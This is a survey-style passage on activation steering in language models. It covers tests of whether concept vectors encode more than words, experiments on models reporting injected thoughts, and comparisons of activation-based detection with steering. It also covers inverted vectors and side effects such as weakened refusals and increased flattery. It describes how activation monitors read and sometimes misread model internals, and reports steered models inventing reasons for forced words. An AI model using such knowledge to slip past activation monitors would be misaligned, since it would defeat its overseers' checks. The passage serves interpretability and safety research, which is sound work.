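All of these controls take the vector as given. Scherbakov and colleagues also ran a test on the texts that a vector comes from. Their vectors are the average activation on stories that show a concept minus the average on stories that show its opposite. If "sorry" appears often in stories about admitting an error and never in stories about hiding one, the vector may be little more than a direction for "sorry" and a few similar words. The test had five steps:

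1. They chose ten pairs of concepts, ranging from pairs whose stories use similar words to pairs whose stories use very different ones.
2. For each pair, they found the 30 words most typical of the concept stories and the 30 most typical of the opposite stories.
3. They replaced every occurrence of these 60 words, in both sets of stories, with a filler noun drawn at random from ten, including "thing", "place" and "matter". "Survival" might become "place", for example.
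4. They recomputed the vector from 200 English stories on each side and measured its cosine similarity to the original.
5. As a control, they did the same with 60 other words.

At layer 21 of Qwen3-8B, eight of the ten recomputed vectors had similarities of 0.94 to 0.98 with the originals. The similarity was 0.91 for universalism and 0.78 for a concept labelled "utilitarian push". Replacing the 60 control words never lowered the similarity below 0.98. The results at layers 18 and 24 were similar. Scherbakov and colleagues conclude that most of the vectors capture the concept and not only its characteristic vocabulary.

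The test shows that most of the vectors don't depend on a few telltale words, but it supports the broader conclusion less well. Sixty words are a small part of the difference in vocabulary between two sets of stories. With "sorry" and "admit" removed, a story about admitting an error can still contain "my fault" and "I should have told you". A similarity of 0.94 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the vectors for warmth and empathy, which are separate concepts in the same collection, are about that similar to each other. Even at 0.96, the component of one vector perpendicular to the other is 28% of the vector's length.

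The control is probably too weak as well, because it changed less text. The researchers drew the control words from all words that occur in at least five stories, and most of those words are rarer than the distinctive words. The test also compares directions, not outputs. Checking whether a vector made without the distinctive words still steers would require steering with it and scoring the text, preferably with the 60 words left out of the score.

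A comparison across models gives independent evidence that the vectors encode more than words. Scherbakov and colleagues computed vectors from the same stories in Qwen, Llama and Gemma, and the similarities between concepts were nearly the same in all three. For the median concept, the ranking of its similarities to all the others had a correlation of 0.987 between models. But under the logit lens, the lists of 20 tokens that the same concept promoted in two models shared only about one token on average. If the vectors mainly encoded the words of the stories, the lists should have overlapped much more. However, the logit lens is unreliable in middle layers, which may explain part of the mismatch.

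### Asking a model what was injected

Lindsey tested whether a model can report being steered. The test has the same circularity, because the report includes the steered word. Lindsey told the model in the prompt that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on half of the trials, then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. On injection trials, Lindsey added the vector for one of 50 words from just before the question until the end of the reply. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model claimed to detect a thought before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly.

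Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best strength and the best layer, which was roughly two-thirds of the way through the network. None of the publicly released Claude models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey counts an answer as introspective only if it is accurate, depends on the internal state it describes, doesn't rely on the model reading its own earlier output, and comes from an internal recognition of the state. He acknowledges that the experiments don't directly demonstrate this internal recognition.

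Naming the word is weak evidence because the vector makes that word more likely whether or not the model has detected anything. Lindsey illustrates this objection, called concept leakage, with a model that naturally answers such a question with "I am thinking about" and then writes "love" because the injection has raised that word's probability. Suppose the unsteered model would write "bread" at that point once in 10,000 times. A vector that adds 8 to the logit for "bread" multiplies the odds by about 3,000, so the model would name the injected concept in about 23% of the trials in which it got as far as naming one.

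A model's claim to detect something is stronger evidence. A vector for bread has no obvious connection to the word "yes", so the yes-or-no answer works like a held-out word. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that Morris and Plunkett made this argument in 2025 and called detection the strongest existing test against such shortcuts. The argument fails if injections make "yes" more likely after any question.

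### Controls for a bias toward "yes"

Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and affirmative answers didn't become more common. The model might also have claimed a detection because this gave it a way to write the favoured word, so Lindsey changed the prompt to invite it to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials. Concept vectors worked at strength 2, but random vectors had an effect only when they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and even then the model claimed a detection on only 9 of 100 trials.

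Counting "yes" answers can hide a bias toward "yes". If an injection adds 5 to the logit for "yes" relative to "no" on every question, a "yes" probability of 4.7% rises to 88%, but one of 0.01% rises to only 1.5%, so the model still almost always answers "no" to that question. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Godet found in 2025 that steering Mistral-22B shifted the logits toward "yes" about as much for questions such as whether 1 + 1 = 3 as for the question about injected thoughts.

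Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts and a much wider set of controls. Detection reached 53.9% in Qwen and 31.7% in Llama at the best layers, counting only coherent answers. The unsteered models never claimed a detection, in 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. They then asked each steered model 20 unrelated questions, with 750 trials per question. Of the questions that Qwen had answered "no" without steering, only "Do you have a special interest in fruits?" got a "yes" more than 3% of the time, at 22.7%. Inside the network, injection mostly left the balance between "yes" and "no" unchanged on such questions or moved it toward "no". In these models, at least, the hidden bias that Godet found doesn't explain the result on factual questions.

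A bias did appear when the unrelated question used the same format as the real one. The researchers told Qwen that on half of the trials they would give it the sensation of having hands, and asked whether it could feel them. At layer 30 and the highest strength, the steered model claimed to feel hands 29% of the time. In the same format, it claimed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Both rates are lower than the rate of "yes" answers to the question about injected thoughts, which was about 30% to 60% in these settings, but some of those answers must come from the format combined with the disturbance from steering.

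Lederman and Mahowald also asked the steered model whether another model, whose conversation it had just read, had received an injection. At many layers, it answered yes as often as it did about itself, although it had no evidence about the other model. At the earlier layers, it answered yes much less often about the other model, and they first took this gap as a sign that the model has direct access to its own state. But when they used longer prompts to ask the model about itself, it rarely answered yes to those either. They now think prompt length explains much of the gap and have withdrawn the claim.

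### Is the report about the concept?

A mismatch control tests whether the model's "yes" answer depends on which concept is injected. The question names a concept, such as oceans, and the researcher injects either that concept or a very different one. If the model recognises the injected concept, the logit for "yes" should rise much more when the two match. Across 14 open models and 50 concepts, the logit shifted about equally in both cases, and no model showed a statistically significant difference.

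In Lederman and Mahowald's experiment, Qwen reported detecting an injected concept but named the wrong one 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those wrong guesses were "apple". The next most common was "dog", at 6.0%. Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21.3%. Apart from "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses were more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without identifying it, and then fill in a typical noun.

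Wrong guesses were unrelated to the injected concept partly by definition, because the judge was instructed to accept any guess in the same semantic neighbourhood, such as "weather" for "lightning". The frequency of "apple" among the wrong guesses is better evidence that the models lacked even partial access to the content, since with partial access their unrelated guesses should still have varied with the concept. The lenient grading also probably makes the rates of correct naming, at most 13.9% in Qwen and 12.9% in Llama, somewhat too high.

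Lederman and Mahowald then stopped the steering at the end of the user's message, before the reply began. Qwen claimed detections about as often as before, but with injections at layers 50 to 90 it mentioned the concept far less often, a significant drop at every layer tested (p < 0.001). Leakage would explain this drop, since steering during the reply directly makes the concept's word more likely. With injections at layers 20 to 40, mentions didn't change significantly, so steering the prompt alone was enough to produce whatever mentions occurred at those depths.

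The two parts of the answer also differ in timing. In Qwen, wrong guesses such as "apple" appeared about 12 words into the reply. Correct names appeared after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and after about 43 for injections at layer 35. A vector that keeps favouring its own word could cause this delay by gradually overcoming the model's default guess.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the model's opening "Ok." with the concept word, for example "Bread." This helped the models name the concept more than it helped them detect the injection. Correct naming rose by up to 17.7 percentage points (from 6.1% to 23.8% at layer 35) and detection by at most 11.4 points (from 22.7% to 34.1% at layer 75). Without an injection, neither model ever claimed a detection when its response began with the concept word.

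### Evidence that the concept gets through

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, designed an experiment to prevent leakage. They steered a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, whose wording they had fixed in advance. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought, so information about the injection could reach the answer only through the stored keys and values of the earlier tokens.

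By default, an injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also explained how a model could access its earlier states, an injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. Answers to questions with clear factual answers shifted by less than 0.2 points, and random noise of the same length had almost no effect. Answers to trick questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points, and in some conditions they shifted more than answers to the question about injections. Part of the effect may therefore be that injections shift the model's answers to any question it is unsure about.

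To test whether the model could identify the concept, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues showed it a numbered list of nine concepts in shuffled order and asked for the number of the injected one. A vector that raises the probability of "death" doesn't raise the probability of "4", so leakage of the word can't produce the right answer. They measured success by mutual information, or how many bits the answer gives about the injected concept, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 3.17 if the answer is always right. The best of 24 prompts reached 1.66 bits, equivalent to narrowing nine candidates to about three. The readings gave 99.9% of the probability to the right number for programming and 89% for death, but never identified cats or bread.

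These results come from applying the logit lens at layer 62 of 64, because the signal weakens in the last layers. They therefore measure what the model computes just before its output, not what it would write. Choosing the best prompt also makes the result look stronger. With the prompt that describes the injection accurately, the mutual information was 0.61 bits, or 1.05 with the explanation included. Lederman and Mahowald object that such readings show only that the effect of steering persists, not that the model recognises it, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. But the objection concerns introspection. For the question of whether a vector carries a concept or only a word, it is enough that the model could match the stored trace to the right item on a list after the vector was removed.

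*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* separates detecting an injected concept from naming it in Gemma 3 27B. The researchers found that injections suppress certain features that promote the answer "No". When they restored these features to their normal levels on injection trials, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. To measure naming, they started the reply with a claim to have detected a thought and let the model complete it. The same change lowered naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%. The two abilities depend on largely different parts of the network. The researchers regard naming as unsurprising, since a vector for bread in a late layer can produce the word "bread" directly.

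They also tested whether the vectors trigger detection just by pushing the model toward answering "yes". If so, at most one of the vectors A − B and B − A could trigger it for any two concepts A and B, because they point in opposite directions. Both did in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of concepts that the model usually detects. In another variant, the prompt rewarded detection but penalised any mention of a concept, and the model still detected injections at a moderate rate with no false alarms. This rules out the explanation that the model claims a detection only so that it can write the word.

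Detection also improves with training. *Steering Awareness* trained models to report injections, and the best model detected up to 95.5% and named 71.2% of injected concepts that were not in the training data. However, *Can LLMs Introspect?* found that models that pass Lindsey's test can't reliably tell a change to their activations from a matching change to their input text, which suggests that they detect anomalies in general.

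One of Lindsey's experiments doesn't ask the model to name the injected concept. He showed a model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and forced it to answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to write that, the model usually called it an accident. If he had injected the "bread" vector before the forced answer, the model more often claimed that it had intended the word and made up a reason. Injecting the vector after the forced answer didn't have a similar effect. The model's answer already contained the word, so a vector that only made it write "bread" would not have changed whether it claimed to have meant it. The vector had to match the forced word, but it came from a prompt containing that word. Forcing "loaf" after injecting the "bread" vector would show whether the match is between concepts or only between words.

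## Detecting a concept in activations compared with steering it

Keyword detectors and LLM judges look for a concept in the finished text. Researchers can also look for it in the activations, which requires a direction but no word list. They often detect the concept by measuring how far the activations lie along a direction, and steer by adding the same direction to the activations. This assumes that a direction that marks a concept's presence will also produce the concept, but in several experiments adding the direction did not do so.

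### Reading a concept from activations

Detection with a direction v has three steps:

1. Run the model on the text and project the activation at each token onto the direction: s_i = h_i · v.
2. Pool the token scores into one score for the text, usually their maximum or their mean.
3. Mark the text as containing the concept if its score is above a threshold.

How a detector pools token scores matters for much the same reason as the choice between keyword presence and keyword share. Suppose a 100-token text about taxes mentions a bride once, and that token scores 9 while the rest score 0. The text's maximum is 9 and its mean is 0.09. Another text describes a wedding reception without any typical wedding word, and every token scores 2, so its maximum and mean are both 2. The tax text therefore ranks higher by maximum but lower by mean. The maximum also tends to rise with text length, as does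 the chance of finding a keyword.

Researchers compare detectors without choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. The AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

An activation detector can flag a concept in text that the model only reads, such as a user's message, before the model has written anything. It may also detect a concept that the text never names, such as a wedding reception described only through its toasts and confetti. But it needs access to the model's internals, and a direction from one layer of one model doesn't work in another model without some translation.

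A detector that projects activations onto a direction v becomes circular when a researcher also steers with v. If v has length 1, adding αv to the activation h at each steered token raises its projection by exactly α, because (h + αv) · v = h · v + α. At a strength of 8.5, a detector at that layer would probably detect the concept whatever the model wrote. The researcher can avoid this by running the finished text through the unsteered model and reading the activations there.

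### The AxBench comparison

Wu and colleagues tested both detection and steering in *AxBench* (2025), the benchmark Arad and colleagues used to test their feature filter. They took 500 concepts, each with a short description, from an SAE for Gemma 2 and had a language model write texts with and without each concept. For the texts with the concept, they asked it to include related elements but avoid copying words from the description where possible.

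The detection test measures how well a method separates new texts with the concept from texts without it. In the steering test, each method has to work the concept into answers to ten general instructions, with up to 128 tokens per answer. Five instructions serve to choose the steering strength, and the other five give the score. The score is the harmonic mean of an LLM judge's ratings for concept (C), instruction following (I) and fluency (F):

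score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 have a harmonic mean of 1.2. The table shows averages over two layers in each of two models, one with 2 billion parameters and one with 9 billion.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a trained edit to the activations | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA, a small trained addition to the weights | – | 0.615 |
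| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both uses | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen by how well it detects | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Prompting for detection means asking a language model to rate the text, while prompting for steering means putting an instruction written by GPT-4o-mini before the request. A linear probe is a classifier that learns one weight for each number in the activation, and researchers can use its weights as a direction.

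The word-count method, a classifier trained only on how often each word occurs in a text, came within three points of the best detector, even though the writer of the texts had tried to avoid the words in each description. A high detection score on this benchmark therefore doesn't show that a direction represents more than vocabulary. The classifier's result is also not evidence that short hand-made word lists work well, because the classifier learned from labelled texts and could use every word in them.

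The linear probe was nearly the best at detecting concepts but nearly the worst at steering. Any answer without a zero rating scores at least 1, so at most about one in ten of the probe's answers can have avoided a zero. Choosing SAE features by how well they detect the concept, rather than by their labels, raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score.

### Why a good detector can be a poor push

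A classifier learns whatever separates the examples, including components of the activations that the concept doesn't affect. Suppose the activations on a text are (w + n, n), where w is 1 for texts about weddings and 0 for others, and n is something unrelated that varies from text to text, such as formality. A probe learns the direction (1, −1), because subtracting the second component from the first cancels n and leaves w. This direction detects weddings perfectly, but steering with it lowers the second component as much as it raises the first, even though weddings never affect the second component.

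The difference between the two groups' average activations is (1, 0), which is the right vector to add for steering. It detects the concept less well in this example because n remains in the score. *Steering LLMs?* gives a similar reason for steering with an SAE feature's decoder direction rather than its encoder weights. In *AxBench*, the difference of means detected concepts as well as the probe and steered more than twice as well, which fits this explanation.

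The explanation can't account for the gap between the difference of means, at 0.239, and prompting, at 0.894. A prompt uses the model's training in following instructions and lets it place the concept where it fits in the answer, while a fixed vector pushes every token the same way. *Steering LLMs?* calls the comparison arguably unfair for this reason, although the unfairness doesn't matter to a user who only wants the concept in the text.

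### Directions that push the wrong way

Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) found, in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, that steering with some directions that detect a behaviour reliably reduces that behaviour. They computed a difference-of-means vector for each attention head, a separate unit within an attention block. The behaviours were refusal, truthfulness, wealth-seeking, short-sightedness and corrigibility, which is the willingness to accept correction. They kept heads whose vectors had an AUROC above 0.85 (0.8 for truthfulness), steered with each vector at more than 40 strengths, and measured how the model's answers to multiple-choice questions changed.

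In all 15 combinations of three models and five behaviours, at least three vectors steered in reverse. One vector in Qwen 2.5 14B detected wealth-seeking with an AUROC of 0.97, but adding more of it made the model choose wealth-seeking answers less often. Because the effect was consistent, subtracting the vector promoted the behaviour.

Torop and colleagues steered one head and measured the projections in later heads that also detect the behaviour, at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. Adding an ordinary vector increased these projections, while adding an inverted vector decreased them, as if the behaviour were absent. The direction of the change correctly predicted whether a vector was ordinary or inverted for 81% of 90 vectors. The researchers treat this response as a sign of the inversion, not its cause, and it remains unclear why later layers react this way.

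Inverted vectors cause problems for Inference-Time Intervention, a common method that picks the heads that detect a behaviour best and adds all their vectors with the same sign. Without steering, Gemma 3 12B scored 0.71 for truthfulness. Steering toward truthfulness left the score at 0.71, and steering away from it raised the score to 0.75. Flipping the sign of the vectors that looked inverted changed the scores to 0.82 when steering toward truthfulness and 0.65 when steering away. Flipping improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments, by between 0.9% and 138%, and all three exceptions were in Qwen.

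The researchers searched for inverted vectors, so the 45 they collected don't show how common such vectors are. The gains from flipping suggest that the best-detecting heads often include a few with inverted vectors. All five concepts are behaviours, and the researchers didn't test whether a vector for a topic such as weddings can be inverted too.

### What watching a feature can't reveal

SAE features have the same problem. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) examines the usual way of finding features for a task, which is to rank them by how closely their activations track the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts. Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with a probability of 34.9%. Setting the top-ranked feature for this task to zero barely changed that probability. Setting the feature ranked 23rd to zero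 raised it to 40.3%, although this changed the activations only a quarter as much. Guo, Li and Chen picked this example afterward to illustrate the problem, but their broader measurements agree with it.

In one toy case from Guo and colleagues, two numbers in the activations are always equal in natural text, and the output depends only on the second. The first number then predicts the output perfectly, but raising it alone does nothing. Ordinary text can't reveal this, because the two numbers never differ there. They also prove more generally that if a push moves the activations in a direction in which ordinary text never varies, statistics from that text can't determine the size or even the sign of the push's effect.

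A gradient like the one in the Plug and Play method can predict how steering will affect a model's output, at least for small pushes. One study compared this gradient with a linear probe on four models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B, and eleven tasks, such as naming capitals and adding numbers. For features chosen for their large probe weights, the probe overstated the effect of a small push by a factor of about 130 to 400, depending on the model. When the researchers set single features to zero, the gradient correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91% to 97% of cases, while the probe did so in 17% to 35%.

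The probe's result is worse than chance partly because a prediction of no change counts as wrong. The probe reads only the last token of the prompt. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, about a third of the selected features had a non-negligible effect that the probe predicted to be nearly zero, mostly because those features are never active at that token. Reading all positions removed most of these misses, but the probe still overstated the effects.

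The gradient predicted well the effect of pushes up to a feature's highest natural activation. At five times that level, which is about where Anthropic's reported steering strengths start, its prediction was off by more than half for most features. A researcher can therefore use the gradient to discard features that do nothing or work in reverse, but still has to generate text to find out what strong steering does.

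### Music features without music

If steering changes a model's features but not its words, a keyword detector and an activation detector give opposite results. *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (Gao, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case. The researchers aimed to measure bias by comparing concept vectors, for example by checking whether "doctor" lies closer to "male" than to "female". For each concept, they trained a classifier at every layer of Gemma 2 2B on 150 short sentences about the concept, written by GPT-4o, and 150 sentences from web pages. While the model processed a prompt, they added the classifier's direction at each layer, one unit at a time, until the classifier assigned a 99.9% probability that the concept was present.

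They then passed the last layer's activations through an SAE, looked up the description of every active feature, and used GPT-4o-mini to identify the descriptions related to the concept. Steering toward music raised the share of active features about music from 0% to 14.74%, but neither the steered nor the unsteered text mentioned music. In another case, the unsteered text already mentioned service, and steering raised the share of features about service from 4.41% to 15.91% with little change in the output. Steering toward food did change the text, and the share of features about food rose from 0% to 14.74%. The music and food figures are identical, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

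A keyword detector could have missed the concept in the music text only if the text were about music without using the usual words. Gao, Wan and colleagues present it as having no music-related content, so a judge should have found nothing either. The simpler reading is that the steering changed the activations without visibly changing the text.

The rise in music features is weak evidence that the model was processing the idea of music. The researchers added the direction at the last layer as well, where they read the features, and kept adding it until a classifier detected music. Music features were therefore almost guaranteed to appear there, just as a projection rises by α after adding αv. Features in a later, unsteered layer would be better evidence, but there is no layer after the last one.

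The music direction may also capture the style of GPT-4o's sentences, so steering may have pushed partly toward that style. The classifiers averaged 99.87% accuracy, but they had to separate short sentences by GPT-4o from web text, and the two differ in style as well as topic.

Steering could also have made music words more likely without one appearing in a single sample. If it raised the probability of a music word from 0.01% to 0.1% at each token, a 50-token text would contain one about 5% of the time. Comparing a few hundred texts with and without steering, instead of one pair, or comparing the probabilities of music words directly, would show whether steering had a small effect or none.

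### Closing the gap with prompting

Several groups have improved on AxBench's steering scores. *Steering LLMs?* replaced the automatic labels of SAE features with human labels. It took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions, and looked for features that are often active in posts with a given tag and seldom in others. It then dropped features with an output score below 0.001, kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag, and chose a steering strength for each pair. These features steered almost as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline but still worse than prompting.

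The study also found that steering with features chosen only by what they respond to often produced the concept in their label. This seems to contradict *AxBench*, where choosing features by detection didn't help steering. But *AxBench* needs one feature for each of 500 fixed concepts, whereas the newer study keeps only the 50 best matches, so it ignores concepts without a good feature.

*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compared a shift adapter, a trained shift of the activations, with LoRA on 500 AxBench concepts in Gemma 2 2B. The shift adapter scored 0.867 and LoRA 0.914, a small but statistically clear difference. These scores can't be ranked alongside AxBench's because the answers were 64 tokens long and the test instructions were different. Such differences in set-up can change scores a lot, as LoRA scored only about 0.64 in AxBench's tests on the same model.

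Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, report the first learned steering method that consistently beats prompting on AxBench. Their method, Flow-based Activation Steering (FLAS), replaces the fixed vector with a small network that reads a description of the concept and the current activations, and then moves the activations in several steps:

h_(k+1) = h_k + (T/N) · v(h_k, kT/N, c)

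Here c is the description, N is the number of steps, and T sets the steering strength. The network v can return a different direction at each step and for each token. If it always returned the same vector, the formula would reduce to ordinary steering at strength T. The researchers trained the network on 16,000 concepts with the usual next-token objective, which taught it to make the language model more likely to write texts that contain the concept, but not to distinguish those texts from others.

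They tested FLAS on concepts that were not in its training data, with the same strength for all of them.

| Score on new concepts | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.762 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer, which writes one vector per description | 0.608 | 0.934 |
| FLAS | 1.015 | 1.113 |

The lead over prompting is large on the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, but only 0.022 on the larger one. That 0.022 may be noise, since the 95% interval for the smaller model's score runs from 0.968 to 1.060. Gemma 2 2B follows instructions less well than the larger model, which makes prompting easier to beat. The result fits Braun and colleagues' finding that steering beats prompting mainly on small models.

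Jin and colleagues attribute the gain partly to the curved, multi-step path. With a single step, the score on the smaller model fell to 0.837, still above the score for prompting, so much of the improvement must come from other changes, such as adapting the push to each token and training on thousands of concepts. FLAS overtook prompting only when the number of training concepts reached somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500.

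The network steers better but is harder to interpret. It adds 97.6 million parameters to a 2.6-billion-parameter model, and it has no single direction that a researcher could project onto a vocabulary or use as a detector.

### Monitoring and steering with the same directions

The opposite approach is to build one set of directions that works well for both detection and steering. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) train a nonlinear classifier at every layer on the last token's activations, using as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept. They then extract the direction to which each classifier's output is most sensitive. For detection, they project the activations onto the directions at all layers and feed the results to a final classifier. For steering, they add each layer's direction to the activations at every token.

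Detection was tested on benchmarks for hallucinations, toxicity, harmful content and untruthful text. With Llama 3.1 8B, the combined detector identified hallucinated answers in one dataset with 93.8% accuracy, compared with 65.2% for GPT-4o reading the same texts. On another dataset, the detector scored 68.4% and GPT-4o 66.9%. An ordinary linear classifier on the best single layer reached 92.8% on the first dataset, so most of the advantage over GPT-4o there came from using activations rather than from the design of the combined detector.

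The same directions steered Llama toward Shakespearean English, particular programming languages, and several concepts at once. Beaglehole and colleagues report that earlier contrastive methods failed on some of these concepts. But the directions come from the classifier's sensitivity, not the language model's, so the method doesn't guarantee that adding one will produce the concept.

In a larger study published in *Science* in 2026, Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues extended this approach to 512 concepts, including moods, fears and personas. They found that newer and larger models were easier to steer, and that detectors built on the concept directions identified hallucinations and toxic content more accurately than models that judged the text itself.

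They also found that directions carry over between human languages. This is evidence that a direction represents something more general than certain English words, since a direction that only made those words more likely could hardly steer a model's answers in another language. Checking the result with keywords requires a translated list and a new baseline rate for each language, because an English list would miss the concept in the others.

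## Effects on text and abilities outside the target concept

A vector that reliably brings weddings into a text may also change the model's answers about chemistry or its opinions on immigration. Off-target effects, meaning any change other than the intended increase in the concept, can appear in four places:

- Features inside the model. Steering raises or lowers features unrelated to the concept, whether or not the text changes.
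- Unrelated tokens. Turner and colleagues' wedding vector, for example, also promoted "OG" and "08".
- Task ability and factual accuracy. The steered model answers more questions wrongly or forgets what the user asked.
- Behaviour. The steered model becomes more biased, flatters users more, or refuses different requests.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early attempt to measure several of these effects together. Researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 SAE features related to social bias and politics, then gave it multiple-choice tests of knowledge, bias and political opinion. For all 29 features, accuracy on MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects, hardly changed between steering factors of −5 and 5 and fell sharply beyond that range.

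Even inside the safe range, steering the features had effects beyond the concepts in their labels. When the researchers raised a feature that fires on discussions of gender bias from −5 to 5, the model's gender bias score rose by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for a feature about immigration. Some side effects were helpful, as two features for neutrality and balance tended to lower bias in all nine categories tested. The researchers sampled only ten answers per question, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

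### Why a push spreads

Feature directions overlap, so a push along one of them also moves the activation along others. If the steering vector v has length 1, adding αv moves the activation along another feature's direction f by α(f · v). At a strength of 8.5, a feature with an overlap of only 0.1 moves by 0.85, and thousands of features may overlap with v by that much. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, measure the total disturbance as the average squared movement along all the other features:

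collateral damage = average over f of (f · (x − h))²

Here h is the activation before steering and x the activation after. Doubling the strength of a plain addition therefore quadruples the measured damage. Nobody can list all of a model's features, so the researchers estimate the average from activations on ordinary text. On Qwen 2.5 14B, accuracy on each of six benchmarks fell as this measure rose, with correlations stronger than −0.9. But if the test runs differed mainly in steering strength, any other harm from strong steering would produce the same correlation.

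A single feature can also have several meanings. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (Joshi, Cintas and Speakman, 2026) shows a GPT-2 feature that activates on passages about fish-spawning areas, transmission lines, alimony payments and alarm clocks. A researcher who steered with it because it responds to alimony would also push the model toward whatever it represents in the other passages, which is one way unrelated tokens can enter the text.

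The third mechanism is that steering can give later layers combinations of activations that no text produces, although those layers learned to process activations from text. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, with probability one, no prompt exactly reproduces a steered activation. Prompts are sequences of tokens, so they are countable, and their activations are separate points in a continuous space. A steering vector almost never moves one of these points exactly onto another. But this holds even when steering is too weak to change a single word, so the proof alone can't explain a loss of ability.

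The distance the activation moves matters more. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) collects activations from prompts with and without the target behaviour and treats a steered activation as out of range if it lies farther out than 95% of them. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that later layers decode activations less reliably the farther they are from the normal range, so abilities decline as steering strength increases. That would explain why Claude's accuracy stayed stable up to a steering factor of 5 and then dropped, but overlapping directions could also contribute.

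### Lost answers and changed behaviour

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy models lose when steered with Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. Auto Steer picks SAE features from a plain description of the desired behaviour. They steered two Llama models toward 14 behaviours, such as being humorous or concise, while the models reasoned through 171 MMLU questions. GPT-4o-mini rated the coherence of each answer on a scale up to 5.

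| Condition | Accuracy, 8B model | Coherence, 8B | Accuracy, 70B model | Coherence, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 64.1% | 4.57 | 85.5% | 4.95 |
| Behaviour requested in the prompt | 66.2% | 4.63 | 86.9% | 4.95 |
| Auto Steer | 46.3% | 2.24 | 73.4% | 3.89 |

The loss of accuracy depended on the behaviour. On the smaller model, steering toward conciseness left accuracy at 61%, while steering toward an educational style cut it to 25%, the same as guessing among four options. Sprejer and colleagues counted answers without the required answer tag as wrong, so part of the loss is broken formatting rather than lost knowledge. Turner and colleagues found almost no damage on ConceptNet, but their check needed only one correct word per sentence, which gave errors less chance to build up. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that steered models often dropped the user's request and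 produced the steered behaviour instead, scoring 49 for coherence compared with about 88 for prompting.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three open models toward about 50 behaviours, one at a time. An LLM judge rated every answer on 67 behaviours, each on a scale of 1 to 4. Steering had a significant effect in 33% to 50% of the pairs of steered and rated behaviours, so steering toward one behaviour changed 22 to 33 others on average. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, whereas random vectors changed scores by about 0.007 points.

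Whatever its target, steering tends to make answers either longer and more thorough or shorter and plainer, and this pattern accounts for about 64% of the variation in its effects outside the target concept. On Gemma 3 4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Cosine similarity between two vectors is the same in both directions, so it can't predict this difference, and similarity measures explained at most 23% of the variation overall. Ong and colleagues cite several studies in which steering toward a harmless trait weakened a model's refusals.

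Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, summarise such changes in one number, which they call entanglement:

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)² over all tests of other behaviours)

If four tests change by 6, −2, 0 and 0 points, the entanglement is their root mean square, √10 or about 3.2 points, while the plain average of 1 understates the changes. Reasoning scores stayed stable in the experiments, with entanglement below 2%, but social behaviour, such as flattery, and moral and political judgments shifted much more. The direction of a shift could differ between models. For example, steering against hallucinations made Gemma 2 2B lean further left on political questions and Llama 3.1 8B further right.

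*The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports that steering against stereotypes suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned ones. An overall score does not distinguish these two effects, so an improved score on the target can hide a side effect.

### Does steering break the model?

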